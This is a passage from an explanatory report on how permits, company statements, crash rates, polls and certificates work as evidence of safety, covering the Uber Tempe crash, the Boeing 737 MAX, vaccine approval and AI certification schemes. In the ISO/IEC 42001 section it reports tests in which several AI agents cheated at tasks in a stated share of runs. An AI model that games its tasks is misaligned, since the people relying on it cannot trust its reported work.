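| 2.5 | A bicycle moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | It was too late to steer around, and a one-second pause on braking began |
| About 1 | No change | The operator looked up |
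| 0.2 | No change | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but it discarded that history whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no past movement. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this. Uber's training course for operators included jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

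The car failed to brake because Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but did not alert the operator that the wait had begun. It then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within set limits, which allowed about three quarters of the braking force available on that road. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

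The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying how Herzberg walked in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, when the British research centre Thatcham re-created the crash with a real car and a dummy, the standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Herzberg would probably have survived if Uber had left the factory system on. Disabling it broke no federal standard, because none required emergency braking.

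### The operator and the missing safety practices

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

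Uber should have expected operators to lose concentration. People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they tend to get worse as the machine improves. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber also stopped putting a second person in each car about five months before the crash. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars.

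On paper, Uber had several suitable safeguards. It banned phones, trained operators for three weeks, required drug tests and pointed a camera at the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber's few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It tested operators for drugs only sporadically. It had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

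A regulator who had read only Uber's policies might have been satisfied. The lack of a second operator would have been easy to see, but the regulator would have had to ask for records of the checks to find out that nobody was watching the recordings. Uber's earlier crashes would not have given much warning either. Its self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

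### Voluntary safety self-assessments

In 2017 NHTSA invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. These reports describe how a company is addressing 12 subjects, including where the car is designed to operate, how it detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails and how well it resists hacking. The agency supplied a template but did not approve the reports or publish any evaluation of them.

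In a statement quoted by the NTSB, NHTSA said the self-assessment reports would show the public that companies were considering safety, and would help in "building public trust, acceptance, and confidence". A self-assessment can give outsiders useful details to question, but publishing one is very weak evidence of safety, because a careless developer can fill in the template almost as easily as a careful one. Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

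The NTSB judged the process inadequate. Only 16 developers had submitted a report, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. The reports varied widely in their detail and the topics they covered, which the Board attributed to cursory guidance, voluntary submission and the lack of any evaluation. Driver inattention was the most important problem in Tempe, but the guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention was "reasonable and appropriate".

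The Board recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every developer testing on public roads, and evaluate whether each plan had appropriate safeguards. It also asked Arizona to require an application from developers and have experts review it before granting a permit.

In a March 2020 letter, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory. It argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate the information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to advance transparency and safety. The first point is reasonable for driving software, and the Board accepted that a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings would be hard to develop. But nobody needs such a measure to ask whether a test car has a second operator, whether its emergency braking is on or how often supervisors check the recordings.

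The NTSB continued to press NHTSA a year later in its *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). NHTSA still lists both recommendations as unresolved.

### Arizona's suspension and Uber's return

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. On 26 March Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's testing, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. The suspension applied only to Uber and did not change Arizona's rules. When the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, any other developer could still test in Arizona the way Uber had.

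Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two operators. If the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for jaywalkers and no longer paused before emergency braking. Uber had previously switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of a technical conflict, but it solved this by moving its radars to a different frequency and now left the braking on.

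Uber chose the route and the speed limit itself, but it also had a permit from Pennsylvania. The state had published testing guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the crash. Applicants had to confirm that they met 12 safety criteria and submit either their federal self-assessment or a plan for reducing risks. For tests above 25 mph, they needed either a second operator or extra training for a single operator, a rule that would have applied to the 45 mph road in Tempe.

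Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, yet all six developers testing in the state had obtained one. Officials told investigators that companies wanted it as a "stamp of approval". The state asked every applicant for more documents or explanations before granting the permit, so companies seeking a trust signal went through a review they could have skipped. The permit was better evidence of safety than a self-assessment because officials had read and questioned the application, though they still relied largely on what the company told them.

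### California, Britain and US federal rules

California requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with an operator, testing them without one, and offering a service to the public. As of January 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, one for testing without an operator (for Waymo, a sister company of Google), and none for public service.

California also required developers to report how often the software or the operator ended automated driving. Critics cited by the NTSB pointed out that a company could improve its figures by keeping the software in control when automated driving should end. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules made testing safer.

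In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after a crash in San Francisco. Another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over. The state's motor vehicle department said that Cruise's cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. It also found that staff had not told the officials about the dragging.

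The Cruise case shows both the value and the limits of a permit. California could withdraw the permit and had a procedure for doing so, but it had approved the service before this fault came to light and relied partly on the company to explain what had happened.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this dependence by making it an offence for a company to falsify or withhold safety information. Under the Act, a vehicle needs government authorisation as self-driving, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. Parliament left much of the detail to later rules, so how well an authorisation shows that a vehicle is safe will depend on the tests used to grant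 it.

The United States still has no federal driving test for automated cars. An entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, on the Office of Management and Budget's website, says there is "no uniform approach" to assessing their safety. It scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first federal standards for how well these vehicles drive, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the strategy imposes no binding obligations. In the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), NHTSA can investigate defects and issue recalls. It also requires companies to report certain crashes.

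Federal regulators are approving new kinds of vehicle before they have finished writing the standards for them. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, once state and local authorities agree. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years while it works to prove that the technology is safe. NHTSA's head said the agency was still creating performance requirements, so the approval cannot mean that the cars passed a federal driving test. The cap is a sensible precaution because it limits how many people an undiscovered fault could harm while the technology's safety is still unproven.

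### Permits, company statements and crash rates as evidence

A permit is evidence of safety only to the extent that the authority turns down unsafe applicants. Arizona's open invitation in 2018 provided no evidence of safety (a likelihood ratio of 1), because safe and unsafe test cars could use the roads equally freely. Pennsylvania's review probably provided better evidence, but nobody has measured how many unsafe programmes it would have stopped.

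A company's safety statement is most useful when it makes claims that outsiders can check. "We monitor our operators" is so vague that it could have described Uber before the crash. If a company said that supervisors review a random 5% of recordings each week, and gave the number of violations they find, a regulator could verify it. Outside auditors can do some of this checking. Waymo has commissioned audits of parts of its safety work, but a favourable audit of a company's procedures, like an ISO 9001 certificate, does not measure how often its cars crash.

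Crash rates come closest to measuring safety directly, but deaths are too rare to tell us much over short distances. American drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles, according to Quartz's *What the autonomous vehicles industry should learn from the Boeing 737 Max crisis*. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. If its cars had been exactly as safe as human drivers, the chance of no deaths over that distance would have been 99.4%. If they had been 50 times as dangerous, it would still have been 76%. A record of no deaths on the route would therefore have had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, which is weaker evidence of safety than a pass in the invented lax test.

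A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If Zoox put all 2,500 cars on the road at once and each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 180 million miles in two years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate far sooner.

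Waymo reports that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This is much stronger evidence than a permit or a self-assessment, because it counts actual harm on public roads. However, the comparison depends on a fair human benchmark, which must account for the differences between city streets and motorways and for the minor crashes that people often fail to report. Waymo also does much of the analysis itself, although the crash reports that NHTSA requires help outsiders check its count.

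Even a perfect analysis would have two limits. Developers keep changing their software, so a record built up over several years partly describes versions no longer in use. Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm, such as when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that federal officials have urged developers to fix this problem, calling a vehicle that cannot safely interact with emergency crews "a danger to the general public".

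### Did Boeing and Uber share one fault?

In 2019, soon after the second 737 MAX crash, two essays criticized the practice of letting companies assess the safety of their own technology. In The Conversation, researchers based in Arizona argued that the Boeing and Uber disasters happened because regulators and industry experts overlooked how people and machines interact, and increasingly relied on companies' own assessments instead of independent tests. The other essay, in Quartz, warned that federal guidance allowed developers of self-driving cars to certify their own technology without safety tests, and cited the MAX as a sign of where this could lead.

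The claim about people and machines fits both cases well. Boeing relied on pilots to counter a flight-control system most of them had never heard of, and Uber relied on one operator to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Both companies also left dangerous gaps in their automated safeguards. Boeing let a single faulty sensor trigger its system, and Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

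The claim about company assurances fits Boeing much better than Uber. The 737 MAX went through a five-year approval process, and the FAA could have refused to approve the plane, but some of the agency's evidence was out of date or incomplete. Arizona never asked Uber for assurances, so it couldn't have relied on them. Uber had not published a voluntary self-assessment when Herzberg died.

The two failures call for different remedies. The FAA needed better information and more independent checking, whereas Arizona first needed someone who would ask questions and could refuse approval. The failures also do not show that a long approval process is no better than none.

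A state that introduces a permit may face a version of the FAA's problem, as California did with Cruise, because the company usually knows more about its cars than the regulator does. Uber would have had to describe its safeguards in a permit application, but Arizona would also have needed to inspect the operation to learn that supervisors seldom watched the recordings.

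## What public trust surveys measure

Trust surveys measure how people feel about a technology, whether they say they would use it, or how much confidence they have in those who make or regulate it. They don't measure risk, although people often cite them as if they did. Pollsters have asked similar questions before and after crashes, which helps show what changes the answers. For the 737 MAX, bookings also give some idea of what travellers actually did.

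### Fear of self-driving cars

The longest-running series comes from AAA, the American Automobile Association, which regularly asks US drivers about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Tempe crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
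| January 2025 | 61% |

Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, linked the rise in 2018 to recent crashes, including Uber's. If AAA interviewed about 1,000 people each time, as it did in 2019, a rise of ten percentage points is too large to be due to chance. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reported that the share rose from 49% to 64% among millennials.

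The Tempe crash probably caused some of this rise, but a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died in California five days later. Fear after both crashes was still lower than in early 2017. The main question was also a poor measure of reactions to the Tempe crash, because it was about riding in a self-driving car and Herzberg was a pedestrian. On a more relevant question, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

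Later survey results track the news less closely. The share of respondents who feared self-driving cars rose most between 2022 and 2023, from 55% to 68%. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that rise months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. After the crash and California's suspension of Cruise's permits, the share stayed about the same, at 66% according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024).

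Fear of self-driving vehicles can fall without trust in them rising. In 2018, 73% of drivers were afraid, 20% would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. In January 2025, according to InsideEVs, 61% were afraid, 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure. Fear and trust both fell because many more drivers answered "unsure". A change in survey method may explain some of this. The 2019 survey was by telephone, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, whereas most of the 888 drivers in the 2025 survey answered online, where "unsure" is usually an option on the screen. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 53% of drivers in 2025 would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

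By contrast, a different survey by AAA's research foundation, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), finds that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis over those six years, and more comfortable with fully automated trains. It includes only licensed drivers who know something about vehicle automation. People can therefore quote AAA figures to argue either that the public is warming to self-driving cars or that it is cooling.

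The choice of cut-off matters as much. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, but 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a close figure from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March, in which 25% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

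In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of this gap must come from self-selection, since nervous people seldom book a robotaxi, but the survey cannot show how much. A ride may also change minds. It lets a passenger see whether the car handles ordinary traffic sensibly, but it gives almost no information about the risk of death. Even a car 50 times as deadly per mile as a human driver would complete a five-mile trip without killing anyone 99.9997% of the time.

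Attitudes and intentions can also move in opposite directions. In 2026, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened while the share who would consider using it had risen.

### Willingness to fly on the 737 MAX

While the MAX was grounded, several banks and research firms asked travellers whether they would fly on it again. Reuters commissioned another poll from Ipsos in December 2020, three weeks after the FAA approved the aircraft's return.

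| Poll | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays, 2019 | 1,765 fliers | 20% would fly on the MAX at once, 44% would wait a year or more |
| Atmosphere Research, 2019 | 2,000 US travellers | 14% would definitely fly on it within six months |
| UBS, 2019 | 1,000 people | 70% would think twice |
| Ipsos, 8–9 December 2020 | 1,005 US adults | 26% were likely to fly on it "right now", 57% unlikely |
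| Ipsos, the same poll | 1,005 US adults | 37% would be likely to once it had flown for six months, 45% unlikely |

NDTV reported the Barclays figures, and Travel Weekly reported the next two polls. Some of the pollsters doubted that people would do what they said. Atmosphere found that over 40% of travellers said they would pay more or accept a less convenient flight to avoid the MAX, but it did not expect that many to do so, according to Travel Market Report. UBS put actual avoidance as low as 3%, according to AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX*.

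The full questionnaire from Ipsos (2020) shows how much the answers depend on what people have in mind. The poll first asked how much confidence people had in the Boeing 737 MAX; 44% were not sure, and only 25% had little or none. It then asked about the two crashes, and soon afterwards 57% said they were unlikely to fly on the aircraft. The two questions differ, so the order does not explain the whole gap, but travellers don't usually get such a reminder just before they buy a ticket. Kahn and Rucinski (2020) report in *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* that only 39% of adults were familiar with the crashes, down from about half in an earlier poll.

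Respondents were also answering about "right now" in December 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading fast and vaccination had not begun in the United States. Asked what worried them about flying, 41% chose the coronavirus, so some of those unlikely to fly on a MAX may have been unlikely to fly on any aircraft. Even before the pandemic, 44% of respondents had never flown for personal reasons. When respondents ranked nine considerations in buying a ticket, 41% put price first and 3% put the maker or model of the aircraft first.

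### What travellers did

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, predicted before Boeing's 737 MAX returned to service that it would soon be flying full. In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), he recalls that after security officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines flight in 2017, 44% of people aware of the incident told pollsters they would pay 30% more and make a stop to avoid United. United's traffic and profits nevertheless rose. The DC-10 was also grounded, after a 1979 crash in Chicago killed everyone on board, and within six months traffic figures showed no sign that Americans were avoiding it.

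But travellers sometimes act on their fears. Southwest Airlines estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed a passenger in 2018. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989, bookings on the type fell substantially but recovered within months. A poll taken just after an accident may therefore predict bookings quite well for the next few weeks but poorly for the next year.

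In *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, Zhang (2020), a student of Barnett's, looked for signs in advance bookings that passengers were avoiding the MAX. Zhang counted occupied seats on online seat maps for one American Airlines route and one Air Canada route, before and after the dates on which each airline planned to bring back the MAX, and found no statistically significant sign of avoidance. The test was weak because many passengers don't choose a seat when they book, the pandemic had cut bookings for that autumn, and some customers would not have noticed the aircraft type.

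The MAX returned to US passenger service on 29 December 2020. American's first flights were full, but Skift (2021) notes that they carried officials and aviation enthusiasts, and that the following days included the New Year holiday. Better evidence comes from United and American's offer to let passengers switch from a MAX flight free of charge. United ended its offer after a few months because "swaps were minimal", a spokesperson told the travel blog TravelGumbo. Cost could not have deterred these passengers from switching, as it might with an ordinary booking. But the number of swaps excludes people who had avoided the MAX when they first chose a flight, and those willing to fly during a pandemic were probably less cautious than most.

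Full aircraft can also hide avoidance, because airlines adjust their fares. Suppose two flights leave at the same hour for $200 each, and some travellers refuse to take the one on a MAX. The airline's software cuts the MAX fare to $180 and raises the other to $220, and both flights fill up. The avoidance then shows up in the $40 fare gap but not in the seat counts. A thorough study of the MAX's return would compare fares and passenger numbers on matched flights, and would allow for the pandemic.

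### After the door plug failure

Trust in Boeing fell after a door plug blew out of a 737-9 MAX in January 2024. The polling company Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Its *Boeing 737 Max 9 Blowout Blemishes Consumer Trust in the Air Giant* (2024) reports that net trust among adults who knew of Boeing fell from 32 points in December to 20 by mid-January. Among all adults, net trust fell from 25 points in December to 9 in February, according to its *Trust in Boeing Continues to Dip, but It’s Not Impacting Airlines* (2024).

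Net trust in airlines rose by 3 points to 18 over the year to February. It would make sense for passengers to blame the manufacturer for a badly fitted panel, but those who distrust Boeing will still board its planes if they trust the airline.

CivicScience found that nearly half of US adults were at least somewhat reluctant to fly because of safety concerns, up 15 points from September. Yet the share planning to fly in the next month was about the same as a year earlier. Newsweek's *Americans Will Pay More To Avoid Boeing* reports that 37% of 1,000 recent flyers would avoid Boeing aircraft. A gambling website commissioned that poll, and respondents did not have to actually pay a higher fare. Boeing told CNN that the MAX was carrying 700,000 people a day, but that figure is also weak evidence of trust, because many passengers don't know which aircraft they are on.

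### A test of stated intentions: full approval of a vaccine

Some polls measure whether people expect an approval to change their behaviour. In June 2021, the available Covid-19 vaccines had only emergency authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That month, the health-policy organisation KFF asked unvaccinated American adults whether full approval would make them more likely to get a vaccine, and 31% said yes. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 23 August.

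KFF's later polls found that 67% of adults had received at least one dose by late July and 72% by mid-September. So about 15% of those unvaccinated in July (5 points out of 33) had received a dose by September. If everyone in the 31% had gotten vaccinated, the rise would have been about 10 points. Full approval did not cause all of the 5-point rise, because first doses had already been increasing since July, and they fell during September.

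Other things also changed at the same time. The Delta variant was filling hospitals, and people vaccinated that summer cited it as a major reason more often than they cited full approval. New York City announced a vaccine requirement for school staff on the day of the approval, and the Defense Department announced one for the armed forces the day after. In September, President Biden announced requirements for federal workers and large employers. Full approval made such mandates easier to defend, so it may have raised uptake among people whose trust in the vaccine had not changed.

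Someone whose chance of getting vaccinated rose from 2% to 4% could truthfully answer "more likely", so the 31% who gave that answer did not necessarily lie or change their minds. KFF also found that two thirds of adults either thought the vaccines already had full approval or weren't sure, and suggested that the answer mostly reflected a general worry about safety. For people with that worry, the lack of full approval may have been a convenient reason for a reluctance that had other causes.

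### Trust in AI, its makers and its regulators

The same caution applies to polls about AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary. About four in five said they would trust AI more if there were safeguards such as independent verification, an answer similar in kind to KFF's 31%. Low stated trust may not make people careful, since two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it.

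Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively.

Much of the same public nevertheless wants oversight. In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, 80% preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. In a poll of 2,000 US adults that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% includes both people who would accept a good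 enough approval process and people who would not accept any.

Surveys about self-driving cars in 2026 show a similar wish for oversight. A Texas poll reported in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) found both support for self-driving vehicles and demand for stronger safety standards. In Batur and Pendyala's national survey, three quarters of adults thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and about one in five trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Past riders were about three times as likely as others to trust it but wanted oversight just as much, so people evidently don't want oversight only because they are afraid.

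People may want an institution to approve AI systems but not trust the one that exists. If most people doubt the government's competence, its approval of an AI system may reassure few of them, even if the tests are good. In one experiment on AI seals, trust rose only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

### Why trust and risk move separately

Trust can change while the risk stays the same. Zhang describes a repeated survey in which the share of people willing to fly on the Boeing 737 MAX in future rose from 32% to 46% over six months of 2019, while the aircraft was grounded and Boeing had not finished fixing it. Trust can recover as memories fade and news coverage moves on, and a pollster's reminder of the crashes can bring the fear back.

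Risk can also change while trust stays the same. The Boeing 737 MAX began carrying passengers in 2017 with a dangerous flaw unknown to them and to most of its pilots. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause 15 more fatal crashes, but it did not publish the figure, so the estimate could not affect public trust. A developer can change the software in a whole fleet of self-driving cars overnight without any passenger noticing.

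A change in trust can be reasonable even when the risk hasn't changed, because people may have learned something. The Boeing 737 MAX was no more dangerous the day after the second crash than the day before, but passengers had much better reason to think it dangerous. Trust is warranted when it follows the evidence a person could reasonably have had, which may not be available until long after the danger begins.

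The travellers who told Ipsos they would rather wait six months were also being fairly reasonable. If 400 of the aircraft each made five flights a day, they would make about 364,000 flights in that time. Judging by the size of its fleet, the MAX had about four fatal crashes per million flights before the grounding. At that rate, the chance of no crash in six months would be about 23%, compared with 96% at the previous 737's rate. Six months without a crash would therefore multiply the odds that the fix had worked by about four. That is modest evidence, but far more than a passenger could get from watching the FAA's head fly the aircraft.

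### Questions that could tell warranted from unwarranted trust

A survey can show whether trust is warranted only if researchers know something about the safety of what they ask about. Most polls ask about a whole technology, or about trust in general. For example, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies* (November 2026) asked about all the leaders at once. A respondent who thought that one company was honest and another was not, or that all were honest but careless, had no way to say so.

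More specific questions would help:

| Usual question | More useful question | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Would you fly on this aircraft? | Is it more likely to crash than the model it replaced, less likely, or about the same? | Whether reluctance comes from a belief about risk or from dislike of the company |
| Are you comfortable with driverless cars? | Which of these named services would you ride in? | Whether people prefer the services with fewer injuries |
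| Would approval make you more likely to use it? | What did the authority test, and has it ever refused anyone? | Whether people know what the approval is worth |
| Do you trust AI companies? | Would this company tell the public about a dangerous fault? | Whether people trust its honesty as well as its skill |

The most important comparison is between named services. Suppose one robotaxi service has one injury crash per million miles and another has four, and 60% of people would ride in each. An advertising campaign that raised both figures to 80% would look like a success in an ordinary poll, but people would be no better at choosing the safer service. If publishing the crash records moved the figures to 70% for the safer service and 30% for the other, average trust would fall to 50%, but people would be much better at telling which service to trust.

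Researchers would also have to find out why people answered as they did, since someone may prefer the safer service because they like its logo. They could tell a random half of the sample a fact relevant to safety, such as a failed inspection, and tell the other half something equally unwelcome but irrelevant to safety, such as a rise in fares, then see how the answers change. If both halves lost the same amount of trust, the survey would be measuring how much people like the company. The researchers could then offer everyone a real voucher for one of the services and record which one they chose.

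## Safety labels and certificates for AI products and companies

Companies can already display several kinds of safety certificate for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. AI Verify is a testing kit from Singapore. AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks, such as handling refunds or writing code, with little supervision. The European Union's AI Act will also make the CE mark compulsory for some AI systems.

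| | ISO/IEC 42001 | CE mark under the AI Act | AI Verify | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organisation's management of AI | A high-risk AI system and its documents | An AI system and the process behind it | One AI agent in use |
| Who examines it | An accredited certifier | Usually the maker | Usually the maker | The scheme's owner tests it, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence |
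| Who pays | The organisation | The maker | The maker, though the software is free | The vendor |
| What the public sees | A certificate | The mark and usually an entry in an EU database | A report, if the maker releases it | A mark, which may appear in a public registry |
| After a failure | The certifier demands corrections and can withdraw the certificate | Authorities can order corrections or a recall, or impose a fine | The maker decides what to do | The vendor fixes the gaps before the final audit |

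### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, was published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibility, monitor its systems and correct problems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which the certifier first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then examines how well the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The American accreditation board ANAB accredited its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that gained accreditation in May 2025.

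The standard sets no limit on how often a model may leak data, give dangerous advice or cheat at a task. Each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. An organisation that has assessed a risk and recorded its reasons for accepting it can therefore conform, even if another organisation would consider that risk far too high.

A certificate for a company also covers both its good and bad models. In tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%. A customer could not use a certificate for how either company manages AI to choose between its models.

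The certificate is weak evidence of how any particular model behaves today, but it may be useful evidence of how a supplier will deal with problems, because a well-run organisation will probably find and fix a bad model sooner.

### The CE mark for high-risk AI

The AI Act sets demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in eight listed areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. The maker must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It then signs a declaration that the system complies and adds the CE mark, which can be digital if there is no physical product.

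These duties do not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for products a year later. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. It explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first.

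That is a sensible reason, since a maker cannot easily show that it meets a requirement nobody has defined. But it means that a CE mark on an AI product in December 2026 does not show that the product meets the high-risk rules. An AI medical device may already have the mark because it meets the separate law on medical devices.

When the rules do apply, most makers of stand-alone systems will certify themselves. In seven of the eight areas, the Act requires only "internal control", so no outsider has to read the technical documents before the system goes on sale. The maker itself checks that its quality-management system complies, that the technical documents show the system meets the requirements, and that its development process and later monitoring match those documents.

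The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where makers can assess their own systems only if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, which is a certifier that a national authority has designated. BSI, a British certifier, already advertises assessments of biometric systems. AI in products follows the procedure for the product, which for many medical devices also involves a notified body.

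As with American cars, self-certification relies on enforcement after the product is on sale. Makers must report serious incidents, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a faulty hiring system is much harder to notice than a faulty brake. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women, each woman sees only her own rejection. Even an employer that reviewed 100 qualified applicants of each sex would expect to find five more wrongly rejected women than men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Complaints alone are unlikely to reveal such faults, so authorities will have to look for them.

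### What the CE mark meant for PIP's breast implants

A CE mark can be weak evidence about a product even when an outside certifier is involved. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with the CE mark. European law treated implants as high-risk devices, so the German company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, examined PIP's design file and audited its quality system. But PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

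French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and PIP's founder later went to prison. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit. It never examined the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and never ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to examine records, inspect devices or make unannounced visits, but had to investigate if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had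 been negligent.

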